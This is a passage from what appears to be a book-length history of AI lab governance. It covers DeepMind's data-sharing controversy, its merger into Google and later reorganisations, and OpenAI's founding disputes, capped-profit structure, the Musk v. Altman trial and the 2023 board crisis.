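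While its founders were negotiating over future machines, DeepMind made a serious mistake with hospital records. In 2015 it agreed with the Royal Free, a group of National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in London, to build Streams, an app that alerted doctors when blood tests suggested that a patient's kidneys were failing. The app used a standard NHS formula and no machine learning. The Royal Free gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test it, most of whom had no kidney problem and did not know about the transfer.

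*New Scientist* revealed the scale of the arrangement in spring 2016. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, investigated and ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free trust had broken that law. It found that patients would not reasonably have expected the trust to use their records to test an app, and that the trust had told them too little. The regulator did not fine the trust, and Streams stayed in use, but the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the work and commission an audit.

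The regulator ruled against the hospital, not DeepMind, because the hospital was legally responsible for the data. But DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the health service and its rules on patient data were. The ruling came about twenty months after the first transfer of records. The regulator had the power to act throughout that time, but it opened its inquiry only after journalists reported on the project.

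In 2016 DeepMind also appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers for its health work, who could question staff and publish their criticisms. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to a new health division at Google, and the panel ended. Its members could not stop Google from reorganising the work they reviewed. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists the panel first among the governance experiments whose failure he describes.

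DeepMind also started a research group on the ethics of AI in 2017. IBTimes UK reported that the group would grow to about 25 people within a year. Its task was to publish studies, and it had no authority to approve or block projects.

### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared for the search business. Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that a few weeks before the release, Hassabis had warned against "moving fast and breaking things" and compared some of his colleagues to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. Five months after the release, he told Mallaby that this was "wartime".

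In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research team, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Google said the merger would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". The merger also ended an expensive rivalry between two teams that competed for the same compute. According to Mallaby, it was also urgent because DeepMind had underestimated around 2019 how much language models would improve as they grew larger.

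Hassabis gained staff, compute and responsibility for Google's most important models, but lost much of what had made DeepMind separable from the rest of the company. Alphabet had counted the laboratory among its "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact on the business. From 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, it included DeepMind in its corporate costs because other parts of the company were using the technology. By 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, and any independent board overseeing Google DeepMind would also have had a say over Google's main products.

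### The ban on military use

Google publicly pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. In February 2025 it removed the pledge, along with one against surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals.

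Google DeepMind builds Gemini, so the deal gave the armed forces the kind of access that the founders had tried to rule out in 2014. The deal may not have breached the sale agreement, whose exact terms are secret and may have been renegotiated by Google. But the founders' condition had failed in practice to limit what Google did with the laboratory's work.

Some staff tried to change the decision. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of lobbying colleagues, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In May some London staff began a campaign for a union, which Nolan calls the first formal attempt to unionise a leading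 AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides still disagreed over which employees the union would represent.

### Hassabis becomes chairman

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and become its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet. He would continue to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily work as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). DeepMind had not previously had a chairman separate from its executives (Engadget, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, 2026).

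In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis described the change as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on AGI and science. Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed such a role and that Hassabis would advise on models and research. Hassabis told the staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to influence what came next. He said Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had already been in charge of the Gemini models for some time.

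Independent reporting supports part of this. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive (*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026). But the change came at a bad time for the laboratory. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and in one week in June the company had lost a co-leader of Gemini to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Some employees told Axios that low morale had contributed to the delay (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

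Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One said that managers had been gradually moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting, and said that most of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. The engineers spoke anonymously and may not represent their colleagues. But it is on record that the person in charge of Gemini now answers directly to Pichai, who had opposed DeepMind's independence ten years earlier, and that Hassabis has an advisory role.

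On the same day, Google announced that Dean was leaving to start a research company called Discovery Loop. He made it a public benefit corporation and told the *New York Times* that, outside a public company, his team might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Leaving gave Dean freedom similar to what DeepMind's founders had wanted, although Alphabet is a founding investor in his company and will supply its compute.

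### The responsibility team

Later in August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move about 90 people who assessed the risks of its AI from DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. These staff tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studied how chatbots affect their users. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the *Journal*'s report, some team members feared they would lose access to Gemini's developers and so be unable to ask the right questions. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the wider reorganisation to early September.

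Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models. Moving evaluators to a separate division could also protect them from the pressure to approve a late model that they may face when they report to the head of model development. However, a lobbying division has its own interest in favourable findings, because it has to persuade governments that Google's models are safe. Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* made the opposite argument, announcing that other responsible AI teams would move into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If that closeness helped, Google needs to explain how the team will do its work farther from model development.

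DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews its research and projects. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names two company executives as the council's chairs, Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer. The founders had demanded a board of outsiders in 2014 because they did not think a company should judge its own work on AGI.

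### Influence instead of a structure

Hassabis has since concluded that he can do more for safety through influence inside Google than he could have through a formal structure. He has some grounds for this, since the safety board collapsed after one meeting and its members helped create a competitor. By staying, Hassabis kept access to Google's compute, led its AI work for more than three years after the merger and could argue with Pichai directly.

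Outsiders cannot easily test this view, because if Hassabis privately persuaded Google to delay a model or refuse a contract, the public would probably never hear of it. The public decisions give his view little support. Google abandoned its weapons pledge and signed the Pentagon deal while he was Google DeepMind's chief executive. He may have agreed with both decisions, in which case they are not evidence of how much influence he had, but they show that the founders' original condition no longer limited the company.

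Hassabis's influence also depends on his position and his relationship with Pichai, neither of which he can pass on to a successor. A seat on an independent board would have remained after its first occupant left. Under the arrangement Hassabis accepted, Kavukcuoglu inherits the laboratory's work and stated mission, but no right to refuse an instruction from Google. In his first memo to staff, which Axios quoted, Kavukcuoglu said that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that the laboratory must now operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

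## OpenAI's founding and the fight over who would run it, 2015–2019

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its best-known founders were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups. They promised to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, with no duty to make money for investors. Within two years they needed far more money than donors were giving, and they fell out over who would control the company they planned to create. Musk left in 2018, sued in 2024 and lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late.

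The lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public, and OpenAI (2024) published more in a timeline of its dispute with Musk. Few large projects have left such a full record of what their founders said to one another. But each side released the messages that helped its case, and some passages are still redacted.

### Altman's argument for a new laboratory

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and if the project worked, the researchers would earn what start-up employees earn. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably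 worth a conversation.

Altman argued in the email that nobody could prevent AI and that he and his friends would be safer owners of it than Google. He gave no evidence for either claim. Musk already agreed with the second, because he distrusted Larry Page's views on AI and feared what DeepMind might do under Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its success would be very bad news. Szilard and his colleagues had reasoned similarly about Germany in 1939, though they feared a dictatorship preparing for war, not a company.

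In June Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation would use its technology "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk answered, "Agree on all." The plan was overreach, because if it had gone ahead and the technology had worked, five rich men from one industry would have made decisions for everyone else. Musk had already accepted this outline of a rival laboratory when he hosted DeepMind's safety board in August for its only meeting.

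By November Altman had a more conventional plan. He, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever was one of the two students who had joined Google with Geoffrey Hinton after the 2012 auction. Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, recruited the rest of the staff.

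### Would another team make AI safer?

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) quantify the curse. In their model, each group honestly estimates whether a step would do good, but every estimate contains some error.

If the step is harmful and each of five groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With twenty groups, it is 88%. This can happen even if no group is reckless. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that a group in this position give weight to the others' conclusions, for example by acting only if a majority would.

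The 41% figure assumes that the five groups make mistakes independently. People who read the same books and talk to the same friends tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five groups always did, the chance would be only 10%. The calculation also assumes that nothing happens unless one of the groups acts, but Altman believed Google had already acted. If he was right, the curse is a weaker argument against founding a second laboratory than against founding the first.

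The case against a second laboratory comes from a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between them.

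If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each one's best choice is *s* = *μ*/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* the greatest ability a team could have. If everyone's ability is public, the leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows, since otherwise the runner-up could cut corners and overtake it. With *μ* = 1 and rivals so hostile that *e* = 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

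| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's ability | 67% | 83% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the result depends heavily on how hostile the teams are to each other. If neither of two teams knew its own ability or its rival's, and each valued the other's safe victory half as much as its own, both would take full care and the risk would vanish. An extra team can even reduce the risk when ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability, because a larger field is likely to produce an abler winner, who can be careful and still win.

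OpenAI's founders fit the more dangerous conditions in this model, because they thought a DeepMind victory would be close to a disaster in itself and they tracked their rivals' strength. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, the processors used to train AI, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000.

A defender of the founders can reply that the model assumes all teams are equally willing to take risks, whereas OpenAI meant to be more careful than the others. If someone will build the technology anyway, a careful late entrant may lower the danger, unless the added competition makes the teams hurry enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose Google alone would run a 20% risk of disaster, and a newcomer with an equal chance of winning would run a 10% risk. The average risk falls to 15%, but if competition raises each team's risk by five percentage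 points, it returns to 20%.

No one could measure either effect in 2015, and there is still no agreed way to do so. The evidence that OpenAI increased the haste is fairly strong, since DeepMind fought for its recruits from the first day and Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT. On the other side, OpenAI said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its own investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would crowd out safety. It has never carried out such a merger, which would have left one fewer team competing.

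### The promised billion

In November 2015 Musk objected to an announcement that would mention $100 million because he thought the figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead and told Brockman, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." On 11 December OpenAI announced that its backers had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

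OpenAI received much less. It said in March 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in all. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million, while Musk claimed more than $44 million in his complaint. He counted payments up to 2020, several years after his direct donations stopped, which may explain the gap.

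The founders chose the billion-dollar figure to make a new laboratory look like a serious rival, before they had a budget that required it. Musk could have afforded the whole sum, but the promise left OpenAI dependent on him, and he could stop paying whenever he liked.

OpenAI's mission helped it recruit researchers who could earn more elsewhere. Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI first offered researchers a salary of $175,000, then raised it by $100,000 the day after the launch because DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. One founding researcher had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year.

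Openness attracted researchers too, but the founders privately regarded it as temporary. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group build a dangerous system. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, if only for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Many people outside OpenAI thought the name meant more than sharing the benefits.

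### What compute would cost

OpenAI could still bargain with suppliers in 2016. That September Microsoft offered it computing over three years for $10 million instead of the list price of $60 million, if OpenAI would help promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. He wanted an arrangement that either side could end at any time, and Microsoft agreed to drop the promotion requirement.

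In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why this modest scale was no longer enough. A large cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but could not make any single experiment much bigger, so a university with one good idea could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to join hundreds of chips and run one experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever believed that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and estimated that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

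The sums the founders discussed rose accordingly, as their emails and OpenAI's timeline show:

| Date | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million in running costs to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion of hardware, in total, to build AGI |
| August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | $200 million to $1 billion in a new company's first fundraising |
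| December 2018 | Musk | Billions of dollars a year |

A charity cannot sell shares, so it cannot offer investors a return. In September 2017 Altman was sure that donors would give tens of millions of dollars but unsure whether they would give more. Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions. Even that would not have lasted long at the prices they were quoting. Brockman also found that potential donors were much keener to invest than to donate.

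In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk, a patron he wanted to persuade, that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and there should be convincing chatbots. He also said that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a program. None of this happened on time. ChatGPT appeared more than five years after the letter, and adversarial examples still fool AI systems. OpenAI's evidence in 2017 was a simulated robot hand and a program that played a simplified video game, too little to support such dates. But Sutskever admitted that several key ideas were missing, and he was right in his central claim that much larger computers would bring much better results.

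### Musk asks for control

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading professionals in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that evening that it was time for the next step. They began to negotiate over a company that could take investors' money.

Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, recorded at the end of August that Brockman and Sutskever would accept near-total control by Musk for the first two or three years if he gave the work five to ten hours a week. They also wanted a way to overrule him in extreme cases and a guarantee that he would give up control after that period, whatever had happened to the other founders. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company, but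 the talks continued.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 13 September he described a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. The least he would accept was a quarter of the votes, or four seats out of sixteen. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

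The plan's weakness was its rule for adding directors. A new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, for as long as he wished, and his share of the votes would have fallen to a quarter only if he allowed it.

### The letter of 20 September

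Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. Then, on 20 September 2017, they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but he had shown them during the negotiations that it was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he said he hated the job. They argued that OpenAI existed partly to prevent Demis Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

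They admitted that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, and that they had not thought seriously about success "because it seemed so hubristic". Modesty about their chances had made them less careful, since people who do not expect to build a historic technology see little reason to argue about who should own it. They also admitted that hopes of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their decisions. Musk had told them that their greatest power was the ability to leave. They disagreed, because they thought a company close to AGI would matter far more than any individual in it.

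In the email, Brockman and Sutskever also credited Altman with standing up to Musk when they had been ready to ignore the problem of control. But they said they had not been able to trust his judgement fully because they did not understand what he was aiming for. They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it related to his political goals. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that the two had at first preferred Musk as chief executive, but that Altman persuaded Brockman to change sides and Brockman then persuaded Sutskever.

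Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay with the nonprofit. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who paid for them to create a start-up. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In private, he told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found some of their messages childish and needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

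### Musk leaves

The nonprofit survived the argument but still lacked money. In January 2018 the founders considered selling a new digital currency to the public. Members of OpenAI's safety team raised concerns, and Musk refused to support the idea because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. At the end of the month he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose profits could fund it. Musk forwarded the suggestion to the others, saying Karpathy was exactly right.

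According to OpenAI, Tesla would have provided a $1 billion budget at once, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. Musk could not make them, because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no owner and he had only a board seat and his donations. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, had sold their laboratory to an owner who could refuse to let it go. Musk announced his departure on 20 February 2018. That December he told his former colleagues that the work needed billions a year immediately "or forget it", and he put their chance of mattering beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change.

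At the 2026 trial, the two sides disagreed about why Musk left. Musk told the jury that his co-founders had decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control and stopped donating when they refused. The emails fit the second account better, but they also show that he was willing to keep funding a nonprofit if the others promised to stay. They did promise, but his direct donations still ended.

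### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors and give staff a financial stake. It was a limited partnership, in which investors share the profits but a separate body makes the decisions. The nonprofit controlled that body. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only those without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money.

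The new element was a limit on what each investor could earn. In the spring of 2018 Altman had talked of 50 times the original investment, but OpenAI set the cap for the first round at 100 times and expected later rounds to have lower ones. Anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. For someone who put in $10 million, the cap would be $1 billion:

| Investor's return without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
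|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Very few investments in young companies return a hundredfold, so an investor who doubted the founders' predictions gave up almost nothing by accepting a cap on returns at that level. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and anyone who believed this would have seen the cap as a huge gift to the public. The cap's value to the nonprofit therefore depended on the founders' most ambitious forecast coming true. If OpenAI became only a very successful software company, nearly all the profit would go to investors and staff.

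In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and in return became its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. A 100-fold cap on returns would have let Microsoft earn up to $100 billion, though OpenAI had led later investors to expect a lower multiple. Microsoft did not get a board seat and the nonprofit kept formal control, but Microsoft gained much of the real control that comes from supplying the compute. OpenAI had agreed to train its models on a single supplier's machines, three years after Musk had insisted on being free to leave Microsoft at any time.

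### Why OpenAI changed its form

The founders who stayed created a company because they had chosen to compete with Google at building the largest systems and had failed to raise enough money for that as a nonprofit. They say they had no alternative. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the capped-profit company was the only way he could see to find the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity", and Musk's own estimate of billions a year supports them on how much they needed. But a laboratory that studied the safety of other people's models would have needed far less, and could have run on donations for many years.

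Musk holds that Altman and Brockman took a charity and turned it into a business for their own benefit. He gave money to an organisation that described itself as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", and a few years later it had investors who expected returns. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers had a journal from the time in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Musk's own conduct weakens this account. He suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit in November 2015, asked for most of the shares in such a company in 2017, and then tried to fold the laboratory into Tesla. When Altman sent him a draft announcement of the new company in March 2019, Musk's only recorded request was that OpenAI make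 clear he had no financial interest in it.

Hao, who interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives, thinks the quarrel over legal forms overlooks what the mission did for OpenAI. She compares the leading AI companies to empires that justified taking land and labour by claiming to bring progress. In her account, a promise to benefit all humanity helps leaders attract talented people, raise money and push aside objections, and it is vague enough for them to redefine whenever they need to. OpenAI could therefore be open or secretive, a charity or a company, and say that the mission required each change.

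The emails give Hao's argument some support. Sutskever valued openness partly because it attracted staff, and Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and listed ways to keep it, including trying to remain a nonprofit. But this kind of argument is hard to disprove, because any successful effort to raise money or hire people for a cause also brings power. The letter of September 2017 is hard to explain if the mission was only a tool. Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to remove, and they risked losing their largest donor over who would control a technology that did not exist. Hao does not claim that everyone was insincere, and she could be right about the mission's effects even if every founder believed in the mission.

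### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a particular charitable purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted as much as $150 billion paid into a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board.

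Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. He spent hours on the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023 and told the jurors that the defendants could not win unless they believed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that no document and no other witness supported Musk's version, and that he had taken part in many discussions about a for-profit company. They also argued, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), that his donations came without conditions, which would mean there was no special trust to breach.

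The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time, and it did not decide between these arguments. The law gave him three years to bring the charitable trust claim. OpenAI said he was too late, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the new company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, by his account, OpenAI removed the limits on profit. He could cite a text message from October 2022 in which he called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch". But he had to show that the harm came after certain cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* places between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. He had read about the new company in March 2019, before any of those dates.

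On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had brought his claims too late. Their verdict was advisory because a judge decides claims of this type, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately. She said substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims on the spot. An expert witness for Musk was already testifying about damages in her courtroom at the time. He had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, or about $3,500 for each dollar given.

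OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the result substantive, while Molo called it technical. The jurors rejected a central part of Musk's story, his account of when he was harmed. They made no finding on whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose, so no court has yet ruled on how far a charity may go in turning itself into a business. The time limit also makes donors a weak check on a charity that changes in stages. A donor who complained in 2019 would have heard that the nonprofit was still in charge, but could lose the right to sue by waiting to see whether that remained true.

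Musk said he would appeal because the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He could not appeal immediately because other parts of the case were unfinished, so on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of 10 August 2026, the judge had not granted this request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language account, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. His AI company, xAI, did file an appeal that summer, but in a different suit, over trade secrets.

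The unresolved claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through exclusive deals for computing and technology and by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing competitors. Swift (2026) notes that three weeks of testimony about fierce rivalry between AI companies will make this harder to prove, and the judge remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". OpenAI has its own claims against Musk, for harassment and unfair competition. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to seek a settlement. She told both sides to send people with full authority to agree to one, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*.

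## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its powers, 2023–2026

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept the legal right to run it. In November 2023 the directors used that right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within five days because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. A year later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to change the plan. Under a settlement of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. The Foundation is one of the richest charities in the world, but most of its directors also sit on the company board it is supposed to oversee.

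### The dismissal

The nonprofit had six directors in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board chose its own members, owed its duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

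The board had six members, so the three outsiders needed one insider's vote for a majority. Sutskever joined them. On Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned the same day. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

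Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also accused him of lying to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

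In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described his part in Altman's dismissal. He had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he admitted that some of what he had believed was second-hand. He also called the dismissal rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati had said through her lawyer in March 2024 that she gave her criticisms to Altman directly and did not support removing him. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them, according to *Harvard Law: Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* by *Fortune* news editor Gioino (2026).

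In these accounts, the board thought it could no longer trust what Altman told it. The directors had almost no staff of their own and relied mainly on him for information about the company, much as the poorly informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model relies on a subordinate. Once they doubted his reports, they could not easily supervise him, and their main remaining power was to dismiss him.

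Altman and OpenAI dispute much of this. OpenAI said Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had nothing to gain from it. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman said he should have handled his disagreement with one former director with more grace.

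The review contradicts Toner less directly than OpenAI has suggested. A director may distrust a chief executive's answers about safety without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. OpenAI has not released the full report, and the two directors who supervised the review had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back.

### Why the board gave way

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to reinstate Altman. It refused, and on Sunday night it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

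On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate both men. More than 700 of about 770 people eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The signatories threatened to follow Altman and said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They also accused the directors of telling managers that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That position was legally defensible, because the directors' duty was to humanity and not to the company's survival.

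The staff had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and the board had not explained itself. Many also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Toner later said that people inside the company saw only two options, Altman's immediate return or OpenAI's collapse. The signatures alone don't show how much each reason mattered.

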